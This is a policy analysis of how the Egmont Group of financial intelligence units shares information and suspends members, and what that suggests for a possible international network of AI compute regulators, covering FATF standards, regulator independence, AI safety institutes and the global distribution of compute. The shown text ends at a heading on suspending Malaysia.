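Forwarded notices need a standing permission, since the recipient hasn't sent a request in which it could name the other agencies that would see them. The members could agree in advance that the home regulator may show these notices to its own analysts and to the country's AI safety institute. Showing them to any other agency would require written consent. Pistillo and Stix describe an American practice that would suit this arrangement, where each document carries a label listing the countries or organisations that may receive it. Norway could put such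 a label on the short notice and a stricter one on the full report.

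## How does the Egmont Group suspend members, and what have suspensions achieved?

If Japan's regulator showed Norway's report to the industry ministry without permission, Norway could stop sending reports to Japan. An FIU can do the same to a partner that breaks the consent rule, and it can also complain to the Egmont Group, whose members can jointly suspend the offender. The suspension procedure is slow and starts with offers of help, but the group can cut off the offender's access to the Egmont Secure Web much faster.

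Since 2017 the group has publicly suspended or disconnected at least six members. These measures seem to have worked best where a government could fix the problem with a new law or an agreement between two offices. They have not worked with Russia, which the group suspended over the war in Ukraine.

### How a case starts

The rules are in the group's Support and Compliance Process. It dates from 2014, and the Egmont Group (2026) last updated it in June 2026. A case can start when:

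- one member formally complains about another, having failed to settle the dispute directly;
- an FIU reports a significant change to its powers, structure or status, such as a move into another ministry;
- assessors applying FATF's standards give a country weak ratings that concern its FIU;
- a member neglects its administrative duties, for example by not paying its dues or not completing the group's census.

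The Egmont Group's clearest enforcement timetable is for unpaid dues. A member that hasn't paid gets reminders 30 and 60 days after the due date, owes a 25% surcharge after 90 days, and may face removal after 15 months. No comparable timetable exists for a member that leaks a partner's information.

The Egmont Group usually responds to poor performance in practice only by offering help. If assessors find that a country's laws give its FIU too few powers, the group can demand changes, unless FATF is already following up on the matter. If they find that the unit cooperates badly despite having adequate laws, the group refers it for training and support, then closes the case. Many FIUs in the Europe II region were only moderately effective in international cooperation and would fall into this second category.

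A slow or unhelpful unit would therefore face sanctions mainly if a partner complained. Partners may hesitate to complain because they have to document the breach and may soon need the same unit's help.

### Which breaches count as serious

The group has graded 68 requirements as low, medium or high risk, according to how much a breach would harm exchange between FIUs. If a case involves only low-risk requirements, the member gets support and the case closes. For a medium-risk breach, the group first checks whether the member has already reduced the danger. If it hasn't, the group tries to provide support. If it can't, or if the support fails, the member must agree to an action plan. A high-risk breach leads directly to an action plan, unless the member has already fixed the problem.

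Using information for a purpose the sender did not approve is high risk. So is letting outsiders into an FIU's offices or computer systems, or choosing its head for political reasons. Sending a request to many countries without a good explanation is medium risk, as is a shortage of staff or money. Failing to study long-term trends in money laundering is low risk, because it hardly affects other members.

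Some of the grades are odd. The group grades failing to give a partner feedback on its information as high risk, but failing to ensure the integrity of staff as low risk. In explaining the second grade, the group itself warns that people could exploit a lack of integrity to influence an FIU's decisions. A corrupt analyst seems much more dangerous to other members than missing feedback. The group can change the grades at any time.

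Members also have time to adapt to some newer rules. They already had to be operationally independent. In July 2025 the Heads of FIU agreed to turn their guidance on independence into formal requirements, according to the Egmont Group (2025). The revised charter lists 18 of these requirements. For example, an FIU inside a larger agency must have its own servers, and offices that only its staff can enter. The Egmont Group will not sanction existing members over the revised provisions before 30 November 2028 if they can show they are trying to comply.

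### An unauthorised disclosure, step by step

Suppose FinCEN gives the IRS the name of the car dealer who owns the account in Juárez, without first asking the Mexican FIU. The Mexican FIU finds out when the IRS writes to the dealer.

The Mexican unit first has to raise the matter with FinCEN. FinCEN might explain that a new analyst made a mistake, ask the tax office to delete the name and promise to train its staff better. Most disputes probably end there, since both units want to keep exchanging information. If they can't agree, they can ask their regional representatives to mediate, but the result binds them only if they both want it to.

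If this fails, the Mexican FIU can send a formal complaint to the executive secretary, who runs the group's secretariat. The letter must identify the rule that FinCEN broke, include supporting documents and show that the two units have tried to settle the matter, or could not reasonably do so. The executive secretary should consider asking FinCEN for its account before accepting the complaint.

The regional representatives then look up the risk grade for the alleged breach. Unauthorised disclosure is high risk, so they refer the case to the working group on membership, support and compliance. Its chair assigns an expert from a pool of volunteers, and the expert talks to both units and writes a report. FinCEN can respond before the working group decides whether there was a breach. The case ends if there wasn't one, or if FinCEN has already fixed the problem.

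Otherwise, FinCEN must draft an action plan with specific deadlines. It might promise to store foreign replies separately, record who opens them and require a second official to approve each disclosure. The working group has to approve the plan, and one of its experts then checks FinCEN's progress. FinCEN must carry out the whole plan before the case can close.

If FinCEN refuses to cooperate, can't agree to an acceptable plan or doesn't complete it on time, the case goes to the Egmont Committee, which includes the group's leaders and the representatives of its regions and working groups. The Committee recommends a measure to the Heads of FIU, who alone can authorise sanctions.

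An FIU may be unable to fix the problem on its own. If an American law gave the tax office access to everything FinCEN held, FinCEN couldn't repeal that law, but the Egmont Group could still impose sanctions. FinCEN would be free to show the group's findings to the US government, and the threat of suspension might help it argue for a change in the law.

The process could take years, because the working group has regular meetings only in January and July. If the Mexican unit complained in February 2027, the working group might discuss the expert's report that July and approve a one-year action plan in January 2028. If FinCEN failed to complete it, the Heads of FIU might give it a one-year warning in July 2029 and suspend it in July 2030, nearly three and a half years after the complaint. The Heads of FIU could act much sooner in a bad case, because the working group can hold extra meetings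 and the Egmont Committee can send a serious and undisputed breach straight to them.

### From a warning to removal

The Heads of FIU have a range of measures, including:

- a warning that the member is breaking the rules and must correct this immediately;
- a warning of suspension, which gives the member one year to fix the problem;
- a ban from meetings, except to defend itself;
- a ban from training sessions;
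- loss of access to the Secure Web;
- suspension, which combines loss of access with a ban from all the group's activities;
- removal, if the member shows no ability or will to improve.

To have a warning of suspension lifted, a member must take concrete measures during the year, not just make another promise. The Heads of FIU can extend the deadline if the member makes substantial progress. They can also suspend the member if the case turns out to be more serious than they first thought.

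A suspended member must still pay its annual dues, even though it can't use the system that the dues help to fund. The rule makes some sense, because otherwise an FIU that rarely used the network would save money by being suspended. The group can lift the suspension only after the member shows that it has resolved the problem.

None of the listed measures forbids other members from dealing directly with a suspended FIU. Members may be able to exchange information with it through another secure channel, if their own laws allow this and they still trust the unit. Suspension therefore makes exchanges slower and probably much rarer, but doesn't necessarily end them.

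### Consensus without a veto

The Heads of FIU decide by consensus, but the charter defines consensus in a way that prevents an accused member from vetoing its own suspension. It means general agreement after due consideration of "any formal and substantiated objection", and the Chair decides whether an objection is substantiated. If the Chair thinks the group has dealt with an objection, a single member can't use it to block a decision.

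The group can suspend a member without satisfying an objector. For example, if FinCEN claimed that Mexico had consented to the disclosure, the group could examine the messages between the two units, find no consent and go ahead with the suspension.

The rule leaves much to the Chair's judgment. One objector clearly can't stop a decision, but the charter doesn't say how many can. Members have some protection because the Heads of FIU appoint and can remove the Chair, and they hear appeals against the Chair's decisions.

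### Cutting off access in an emergency

The Chair can suspend an FIU's access to the Secure Web without waiting for a meeting, because delay would be dangerous if somebody was already misusing members' information. The Chair must first consult the Egmont Committee and have substantiated grounds for regarding the unit as a security threat to the group. The Chair must then report immediately to the Heads of FIU so that they can confirm the decision. Any compliance case against the unit continues separately.

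Six members have publicly lost access or membership rights since 2017:

| Member | Measure | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nigeria** | Suspension, July 2017 | Leaks and lack of independence | Returned in 2018 after a new law |
| **El Salvador** | Suspension, October 2018 | Lack of autonomy | Has since returned |
| **Vatican** | Loss of Secure Web access, November 2019 | Police seized documents from the FIU | Access restored in January 2020 |
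| **Afghanistan** | Loss of Secure Web access, August 2021 | Situation in the country | Unclear |
| **Russia** | Restrictions, December 2022; suspension, October 2023 | War in Ukraine and the FIU's stance | Apparently still suspended |
| **Colombia** | Loss of Secure Web access, September 2024 | Unauthorised disclosure | New decree in April 2026; return of access unclear |

An FIU can lose access without having done anything wrong. The group disconnected Afghanistan's unit on 15 August 2021, the day the Taliban took Kabul, according to the Egmont Group's *Statement on FinTRACA, FIU Afghanistan*. The group expressed solidarity with the unit's staff and did not accuse them of anything. Without the disconnection, whoever took over the unit's offices might have been able to read messages from other countries.

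The Vatican's FIU was also partly a victim. Police seized documents from it in 2019, and the seizure could have given the police information that foreign FIUs had supplied in confidence. The group restored the unit's access about two months after cutting it off, once the unit had signed an agreement with the Vatican's prosecutor. The problem was unusually easy to solve because only two offices in a very small state had to agree.

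### Nigeria and El Salvador

Nigeria's FIU used to be part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the country's anti-corruption agency. The Egmont Group suspended the unit over leaks of confidential information and its lack of independence. Better security might have reduced the leaks, but making the unit independent required legislation. In 2018 Nigeria passed a law that made the unit autonomous, and the group lifted the suspension the same year.

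The suspension probably helped bring this about, since it gave Nigeria an urgent and specific reason to pass the law. It's hard to say how much it mattered on its own, because FATF can also put pressure on countries in this position. The unit has at least regained other members' trust. In July 2026 one of the unit's officials sat on the board that oversees the Secure Web, according to the Egmont Group.

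El Salvador's case is less informative. Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* (2023) mentions that the group suspended the Salvadoran FIU for lack of autonomy and later let it return. The unit was clearly in good standing by July 2025, when the group chose it for the Secure Web board. But little public information exists on when it returned or what it had to change. It may have carried out a major reform, or the group may have accepted less.

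### A president discloses a report

Colombia's case came closest to the car dealer example, except that the head of state made the disclosure. In 2024 President Gustavo Petro publicly revealed confidential information that Colombian officials had obtained through the Egmont Group, according to ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*.

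On 23 September 2024 the Egmont Group (2024) announced that the Heads of FIU had confirmed that the Colombian unit had lost access to the Secure Web. It called this an emergency measure that would last while it assessed the situation. The Chair also pointed out that political interference in one FIU can expose other members' confidential information.

The press was still reporting the loss of access in late 2025, when the unit's head resigned. The director of Colombia's national intelligence agency took over temporarily, according to El Cronista. This is unlikely to have reassured foreign FIUs that the unit was independent of the government.

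The government addressed the disclosure directly in April 2026, 19 months after the group's announcement. Under the Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026), the Colombian FIU may give a foreign unit's information only to recipients that the foreign unit has authorised. If the FIU thinks national security or human rights require it to inform somebody else, it must explain why and wait for permission. UIAF's *Informe de gestión 2026* (2026), the FIU's own report from that July, lists completing an action plan for access to the secure channel among the year's achievements. It is unclear whether the group has restored access.

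The decree gives Colombian officials a good legal reason to refuse a president who wants to publish a foreign report, but it doesn't protect them from being dismissed for refusing. The government can freely appoint and dismiss the people in all 123 UIAF posts. The group's newer independence requirements cover the hiring and dismissal of an FIU's staff and leaders, so this could become a separate problem for Colombia after the grace period ends.

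UIAF continued to work with foreign agencies in the first half of 2026. It met with the FBI three times about cases, and once with the Cuban embassy to share information about a request from Cuba's FIU. Embassy meetings are less convenient than secure messages, but evidently they can be used instead. UIAF's staff also attended Egmont meetings in Arusha, Tanzania, so the loss of access had not shut the unit out of the group completely.

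### Russia

The Heads of FIU first took measures against Russia's FIU, Rosfinmonitoring, on 13 December 2022, almost ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Egmont Group (2022), they barred it from hosting meetings and removed it from leadership, advisory and representative positions. Its staff could attend meetings only online, if the host made that possible.

They also ended Rosfinmonitoring's agreement to support the group's secretariat and postponed its payments until the crisis was over. The group wanted its policies to be consistent with international financial sanctions, which may explain why the payments were postponed. The measures did not cut off Rosfinmonitoring's access to the Secure Web.

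The Egmont Group fully suspended Rosfinmonitoring on 18 October 2023. The Heads of FIU made the decision after three hours of discussion at an extraordinary online meeting, Couvée reported in *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*. Rosfinmonitoring lost access to the Secure Web and to the group's reports on money-laundering methods, and could no longer take part in joint analysis.

The Egmont Group (2023) referred to the war's devastating effects, including on Ukraine's FIU. It also blamed Rosfinmonitoring's "position regarding the actions and policies of its government" and how the unit had communicated, but gave no details. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Brian Nelson* (2023) attributed the suspension to the invasion.

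Znotina, a former head of Latvia's FIU, made a more specific accusation in *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*, describing Rosfinmonitoring's requests for information as political and aimed at opponents. If true, this would by itself be a serious abuse of the network, and the group could have pursued it through an ordinary complaint. However, the group's statement did not accuse Rosfinmonitoring of making such requests.

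Rosfinmonitoring replied that the decision was "all politics", had no legal grounds and violated the group's charter. It complained that the group had ignored the well-argued positions of many other FIUs, and warned that some international investigations would stop, TASS reported. It also promised to work with interested countries through other channels. On 30 November its head, Yury Chikhanchin, told President Putin that Russia could no longer receive the information it had requested online and was looking for alternatives, according to TASS's *Suspending Russia’s Egmont membership only helps criminal underbelly*.

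Russia's legal objection has some merit. The group called itself apolitical in the statement announcing the suspension, and it didn't name a specific rule that Rosfinmonitoring had broken or list what it should fix. The suspension lasts as long as the group considers it necessary to protect its interests and objectives. Nigeria could address its suspension by passing a law and the Vatican by signing an agreement, but even if Rosfinmonitoring rewrote all its procedures, it would still belong to a government at war with another member's country.

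The other members still had a good reason to act. Exchange between FIUs depends on trust, which the group now grades as a high-risk requirement. A request from Ukraine about a suspected money launderer could contain names, addresses and bank details that would be useful to Russian intelligence. If the group had waited for proof that Rosfinmonitoring had misused such information, the harm might already have occurred.

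The suspension therefore makes more sense as protection for other members than as a way to change Russia's behaviour. But the protection came late, since Rosfinmonitoring kept its access for almost 20 months after the invasion. The suspension also means that FIUs tracing money through Russian banks have lost their usual way of requesting information.

Russia still appears to be suspended. The group's statement after its July 2026 meeting did not mention Russia's return. FATF also left Russia's status unchanged that autumn, according to Interfax's *FATF оставила без изменений статус РФ, исключила четыре страны из "серого" списка* (2026).

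### Does the threat of suspension deter members?

The Nigerian, Vatican and Colombian cases suggest that a government will often make changes to regain access, provided it values the network and knows what the group wants. They are much weaker evidence about whether fear of suspension makes members obey the rules, because members who obey for that reason would never appear in a list of cases.

Six members is about 3% of the current 186. The figure may be low because the threat of sanctions deters violations, because most FIUs would protect each other's information anyway, or because their partners don't notice when they fail to. The true number of sanctions may also be higher, since the Heads of FIU decide case by case whether to announce one and may keep some quiet to spare an FIU's reputation.

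Better evidence would include how many formal complaints are made each year, how many the group upholds and how many members complete their action plans. Two Egmont working groups are due to review the new process two years after it takes effect. They could publish these figures without naming the members involved.

The known cases also involve unusually visible events, such as a police seizure, a war and a disclosure by a president. The threat of suspension may do little to deter breaches that a partner is unlikely to notice, even if suspension is a severe penalty.

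## What supports the Egmont Group from outside, and do compute regulators have an equivalent?

The Egmont Group can suspend an FIU, but it can't make a country create one. The pressure to do so comes from FATF, which requires every country to have an FIU and publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards. Compute regulators have no equivalent. Governments haven't agreed which training runs companies must report, and nobody checks whether a country collects the reports. An international network of AI safety institutes exists, but it works on methods for testing models, and most of its members can't make a developer report anything.

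The Egmont Group started eight years before FATF required countries to have an FIU, so a compute network might also be able to start before a complete set of standards exists.

### The standards behind an exchange

FinCEN can ask about the account in Juárez only because Mexico has already made money laundering a crime, required its banks to report suspicions, created an FIU and given that unit the legal power to answer. Each step corresponds to part of FATF's standard, a set of 40 recommendations. FATF adopted the current version in February 2012 and last amended it in June 2026 (FATF 2012).

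Under the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 3, countries should make money laundering a crime, and under Recommendation 20 they should require banks to report suspicious transactions. Recommendation 29 calls for each country to have an FIU that receives and analyses these reports and passes on the results. If Mexico had ignored it, FinCEN, the US FIU, would have no Mexican unit to contact. Under Recommendation 40, a country's authorities should be able to help their foreign counterparts quickly, both on request and on their own initiative. Without that ability, the Mexican unit might know who owns an account FinCEN asks about but have no legal power to share the name.

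Egmont Group members affirm these standards in the group's Principles. The group's charter uses the definition of an FIU in Recommendation 29 and makes FATF's explanatory note equally binding. Under the note, an FIU should have access to police and administrative records and be able to ask businesses for more information. If another domestic authority requests information from an FIU's files, the FIU decides whether to share it.

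FATF also has to keep the standard up to date. It extended the rules to virtual assets such as bitcoin in October 2018, nearly ten years after bitcoin's launch, and added detailed requirements in June 2019. A compute standard would need to change much faster, since better chips and training methods can make a FLOP threshold obsolete within a few years.

### How FATF makes neglect costly

Assessors from other countries visit each country and grade it on every FATF recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They also grade how well the country's measures work in practice. Regional bodies modelled on FATF evaluate countries that don't belong to it, so the evaluations cover more than 200 jurisdictions.

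A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The much shorter "black list" is for countries whose weaknesses are so serious that FATF asks other countries to protect themselves. Iran and North Korea have been on it for many years.

The lists work largely through banks. FATF's *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996) already recommended that financial institutions give special attention to business with countries that applied the standards poorly. A foreign bank may therefore ask a customer in a listed country for more documents, charge more or refuse the account. This can hurt the country even if no government penalizes it.

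The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), which found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Many developing countries attract no more capital than that in a typical year, so the true average may well be smaller. Grey-listed countries also tend to have weak institutions, which deter investors anyway, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two effects.

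Payment records suggest a more modest effect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent didn't change.

Listing also seems to change laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others, especially if they were closely tied to international markets. This is good evidence that governments respond to the lists, but passing a law is easier than carrying it out. A government can create an FIU to get off the list and then give it too few staff to do its job.

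Critics also object that the burden falls most heavily on poor countries, which have the fewest officials to spare for an evaluation and have appeared on the grey list far more often than rich ones. FATF changed its criteria in 2024 to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It now usually leaves the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk. It has never listed the United States, although assessors in 2016 gave the country the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies.

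Some governments have also applied the standards too broadly, particularly to charities. FATF revised its recommendation on non-profit organisations in 2016 to make clear that not all of them were high risk, and amended it again in 2023 to keep the measures focused. In February 2025 it told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are low. Similarly, a government that feared a bad evaluation under a compute standard could make every university laboratory file reports meant for frontier developers.

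### Getting into the Egmont Group

FATF's standards require countries to set up FIUs, but the Egmont Group decides which of them to admit and trust with other members' information. An applicant has to meet the definition of an FIU and be fully operational. It must also be willing and legally able to exchange information with all other members, so a unit can't join and share only with its country's allies.

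The Egmont Group's *Membership Applications* describes how a unit joins. The applicant sends a letter and copies of its country's laws in English. Existing members then volunteer as sponsors, who advise the applicant, follow its progress and eventually visit its offices to check whether it works as an FIU in practice. The monitoring has no fixed length, so a unit that still lacks a database or a legal power can take as long as it needs.

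After the final visit, the sponsors write a report on whether the unit qualifies, which the applicant doesn't see. Egmont's membership working group discusses the report but can't recommend a candidate at the first session that considers it. Since these sessions normally take place every January and July, an applicant has to wait about six months even if nobody has any doubts. The Heads of FIU make the final decision. The new member then commits to the charter in writing and receives instructions for connecting to the Secure Web.

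Sponsors who have spent years helping a neighbour may be reluctant to fail it, but the second session gives other members time to raise concerns. The slow pace also makes sense for security, since a badly run unit could leak other countries' reports from its first day on the system.

If a compute network applied these tests now, it might have one member, the EU's AI Office, which is operational, receives notices of large training runs and can share confidential information abroad under certain conditions. The United States would fail at the first step because no federal agency collects such reports.

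The Egmont Group's observer rules offer a partial solution. International organisations that fight money laundering can attend its annual meeting and propose projects, but can't vote. A compute network could give similar status to governments that are still drafting a reporting law. Their officials could help write the common forms and get to know their future colleagues without receiving any reports.

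### Eighteen requirements for independence

FATF requires FIUs to be operationally independent, meaning they can decide what to analyse, request and share without political or other interference. The Egmont Group cared about independence long before it had a detailed list of requirements, as Nigeria's suspension in 2017 showed. Its revised charter breaks the principle into 18 requirements that an inspector could check. The Egmont Group marks only four of them as coming from FATF's Recommendation 29, so its rules on independence go well beyond FATF's.

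The unit must be free to set its own priorities, close cases, choose who receives its analysis and decide how to answer requests. It must also be able to sign its own agreements with foreign units. Otherwise, a minister who disliked a partner country could block an exchange by not signing an agreement.

Others protect the people who make those decisions. A country should appoint the head of its FIU on merit, not politics, and quickly enough to avoid a vacancy. It may dismiss the head only for documented poor performance or a breach of duty. The head chooses the staff, and a parent agency may not impose its own people or borrow the FIU's analysts for other work. Staff who act in good faith should be safe from prosecution and lawsuits.

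The unit also needs control of its money and data. It must have an adequate budget, be able to spend it as its work requires, and decide when its staff need to travel. Travel matters because a ministry that refused every trip could cut the unit off from the meetings where members build trust. The unit must also withhold its files from its parent agency. In return, it has to account for its activities, for example through reports to parliament, and be open about its funding.

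Finally, evaluators must look at how all this works in practice. A legal guarantee of a five-year term for the head means little if the last three heads resigned after a call from the president's office.

Existing members that can't comply by the November 2028 deadline can ask for more time if they have a good reason. The Egmont Group expects the project to require enforcement procedures, and its *News and Events* page lists new guidance on independence, dated 2 November 2026. It is too early to say whether the requirements have changed anything.

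The bodies that might become compute regulators would struggle to satisfy this list. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that also promotes Europe's AI industry. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the ministry for science and technology, which wants AI companies to invest in the country. Japan's institute is part of an agency that the industry ministry oversees. In the earlier example, that was the ministry Norway most wanted to keep from seeing its report.

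A compute network wouldn't need all 18 requirements at the start. The most urgent are separate storage, control over who sees foreign reports, and protection for officials who refuse to give those reports to a minister. A government could meet these without creating a new agency.

### What governments have agreed on compute

Governments have no shared standard that requires companies to report training runs. The most recent attempt at a common approach to advanced AI is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. Canada, Japan and Norway, three of the four countries in the divided training run example, signed it. Malaysia, the fourth, did not, and neither did the United States or China.

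The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. The declaration does not require anyone to tell a government before a large training run starts, and it sets no compute threshold.

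Governments therefore also lack a common definition of what a company must report. The European threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's is 10<sup>26</sup>, and the laws attach different duties to them. These differences don't have to stop an exchange, since banks' reporting rules vary too. But if two regulators count a project's compute differently, each could accuse an honest developer of giving the other a false figure.

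A more basic difference is that countries agree on what counts as wrongdoing in finance but not in compute. Two FIUs can usually agree that laundering drug money is a crime, whereas a large training run is legal almost everywhere. A compute network could avoid this problem by choosing a narrower purpose, such as checking whether companies have reported their runs completely and correctly. Governments could agree that a false or missing report is an offence even if they disagreed about how dangerous the models were.

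Most countries also haven't named an agency to receive training-run reports. This is one of the easier gaps to fill, because a government can appoint a contact office in a few weeks, and the office could at least take calls from abroad while parliament debated a reporting law. Creating a power to share the reports would take longer, because company information often comes with a legal duty of secrecy. The reporting section of the American draft rule for cloud companies didn't include such a power.

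Nobody evaluates countries on any of this. An evaluator could start by asking each regulator which of ten publicly known large models it had received notices about, and comparing the answers with where the developers and data centres are. It could also send each regulator a practice request and time the reply. These checks would take far less work than a FATF evaluation and would find the worst gaps.

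### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the closest thing to an existing group of compute regulators. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

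The network took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflected a narrower focus on the science of testing models. This took the network further from the work of a regulator, which has to find out what companies are doing even when they don't want to disclose it.

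Its main product so far is a guide for independent evaluators, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The British institute, AISI, summarises the guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best in a test, and keep proper logs. This helps two institutes that test the same model to understand each other's results, but it wouldn't help Japan find out about chips in Malaysia.

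Most of the members can't compel reports. The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers. South Korean developers have to send safety results to the science ministry, which is separate from the country's institute. The EU is the clear exception, because its AI Office takes part in the network and also enforces the AI Act. A developer that declined to describe its next training run to one of the other members would probably face no legal penalty.

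The members also share information for different reasons than FIUs do. In one paper, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about how evaluators test models, except for details that could help people build a weapon or cheat on a test. Openness makes sense for testing methods because they improve when more people check them. But training-run reports consist mostly of company secrets, and an institute that is good at publishing may have little practice at protecting confidential information.

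National interests play a part even in this technical work. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, says the institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is not improper, but it differs from the job of an FIU, which is supposed to decide what to share without political interference.

The network could still be useful as a meeting place. FIU staff first discussed forming a separate group alongside FATF events, and the institutes' technical staff now meet several times a year. If some of their governments pass reporting laws, the officials who handle the reports might well come from these institutes or know people there.

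### Standards first or a network first?

The main international proposals, including those of Ho and colleagues and of Egan and Heim, favour something like FATF. The case for starting there is that regulators can't exchange reports that nobody has to file, and a country that collects them may lose data centres to one that doesn't.

The Egmont Group's history seems to support starting cooperation before formal rules are in place. The group began in 1995 as an informal forum and adopted a charter only in 2007. On this view, regulators that already hold useful information should start talking now and develop the rules later.

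FATF had already done quite a lot by June 1995, and how far the comparison holds depends on that work. Governments had agreed in a 1988 UN convention to make laundering drug money a crime. FATF issued its first recommendations in 1990, and its members were soon evaluating each other. At that stage FATF asked countries only to permit or require banks to report suspicions, but a 1991 EU directive made such reports compulsory in member states.

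FATF's revision of June 1996 made reporting mandatory but did not yet require an FIU, and the reports could go to any "competent authorities". It also asked countries to consider making banks report every currency transaction over a set size to one national agency, which would keep the reports in a computer database. That agency was the closest the early standards came to an FIU. Its reports would have been triggered by size rather than suspicion, as reports on training runs are.

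| | Finance, June 1995 | Compute, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed wrongdoing** | Laundering drug money | None |
| **Reports from companies** | Compulsory in the EU and some other countries | Compulsory in the EU; little elsewhere |
| **National agencies** | At least 13, created without a FATF duty | One clear case, the AI Office |
| **Exchange abroad** | Encouraged by FATF | Permitted by EU law under conditions |
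| **Outside evaluation** | FATF members evaluated each other | None |
| **Public listing** | None until 2000 | None |

The Egmont Group then helped write the standard that now supports it. By 2003, when FATF first told countries to create an FIU, 84 FIUs already existed, according to the IMF's *Financial Intelligence Units*. FATF's definition of an FIU closely followed the one Egmont had adopted in 1996, and FATF now expects FIUs to apply for Egmont membership. The strongest outside pressure, FATF's published lists, also came after the network, starting in 2000.

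In finance, a short set of common rules came first, then the network, and then detailed standards based on what its members had learned, so neither side of the dispute is quite right. The informal start worked because several countries already had agencies with reports to exchange. If compute regulators started the same way today, the AI Office would have almost nobody to exchange training-run reports with.

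A compute network probably needs reporting laws in at least three or four countries with many large data centres or leading developers. Those countries could agree on a counting rule, a contact office and confidentiality terms without setting up a world organisation. They could leave peer evaluation until they had seen what goes wrong in real exchanges. Listing could come later still, and its effect would depend on whether chip makers and cloud companies treated listed countries as cautiously as banks do.

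The best argument against letting the standards develop as slowly as they did in finance is how long it would take. The Egmont Group adopted its charter 12 years after its first meeting. At the same pace, a compute network that first met in 2027 would adopt its charter in 2039.

Governments could start sooner with reports of serious incidents, which the EU and California already require from developers. An incident report also gives a foreign regulator an immediate reason for concern. The signatories of the Paris Declaration committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They also see value in classifying incidents the same way and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they haven't agreed to set one up. Regulators could use incident reports to test a secure channel and a consent rule before any of them had to send details of a lawful training run.

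## Would suspension work among a few computing powers?

If a network of compute regulators copied Egmont's rules, its members could suspend a regulator that leaked their reports. Suspension would probably work against a small country that depends on imported chips. It would work badly against the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, because the other members would lose the reports they needed most. The strongest other way to put pressure on a large member is to restrict its access to advanced chips, but the US government largely controls that access.

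### Who has the compute

Epoch AI has made several estimates of how the world's AI compute is divided. They measure different things, but all show a large American lead.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips, by owner | Late 2025 | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% |

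The destination figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are the newest and combine customs records with data on the chips China makes itself. Customs records are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute rose to 78%.

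The location figures, also from Epoch AI, are less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

The five companies in the ownership figures are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimated their combined share at 63% at the start of 2024, counting each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases these estimates on chip makers' disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. It credits a chip to its owner even if it is abroad or rented to another company. The Chinese share, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's compute.

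Very few companies would have large training runs to report. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, all American or American-owned. Each used the equivalent of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their chips. Poleg shows that the United States and China account for almost all the compute used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

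This is unlikely to change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with 69%.

### One member in 186, or one in ten

Suspending one of Egmont's 186 members cuts 185 of the network's 17,205 possible pairs of members, or about 1%. In a network of ten regulators, suspending one would cut 9 of 45 pairs, or 20%.

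Counting pairs understates the difference, because it treats all members as equally important. If companies filed 200 notices a year, divided among countries in proportion to their compute, 144 would go to the American regulator. FinCEN is a very large FIU, but its share of reports within Egmont is much smaller. The 4.6 million suspicion reports it received in 2023 equal about a fifth of the total for Egmont's members in 2024.

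These numbers are a reason not to rely on suspension. The other members would have to give up most of their information to punish a leak, while the suspended state could still watch its own companies and so might lose little. Every member could foresee this, so nobody would propose suspension, and the largest member could break the rules without much fear.

This is a prediction about how governments would behave, and no compute network exists to test it. It also assumes that reports are the only thing members want from each other.

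### Suspending Malaysia

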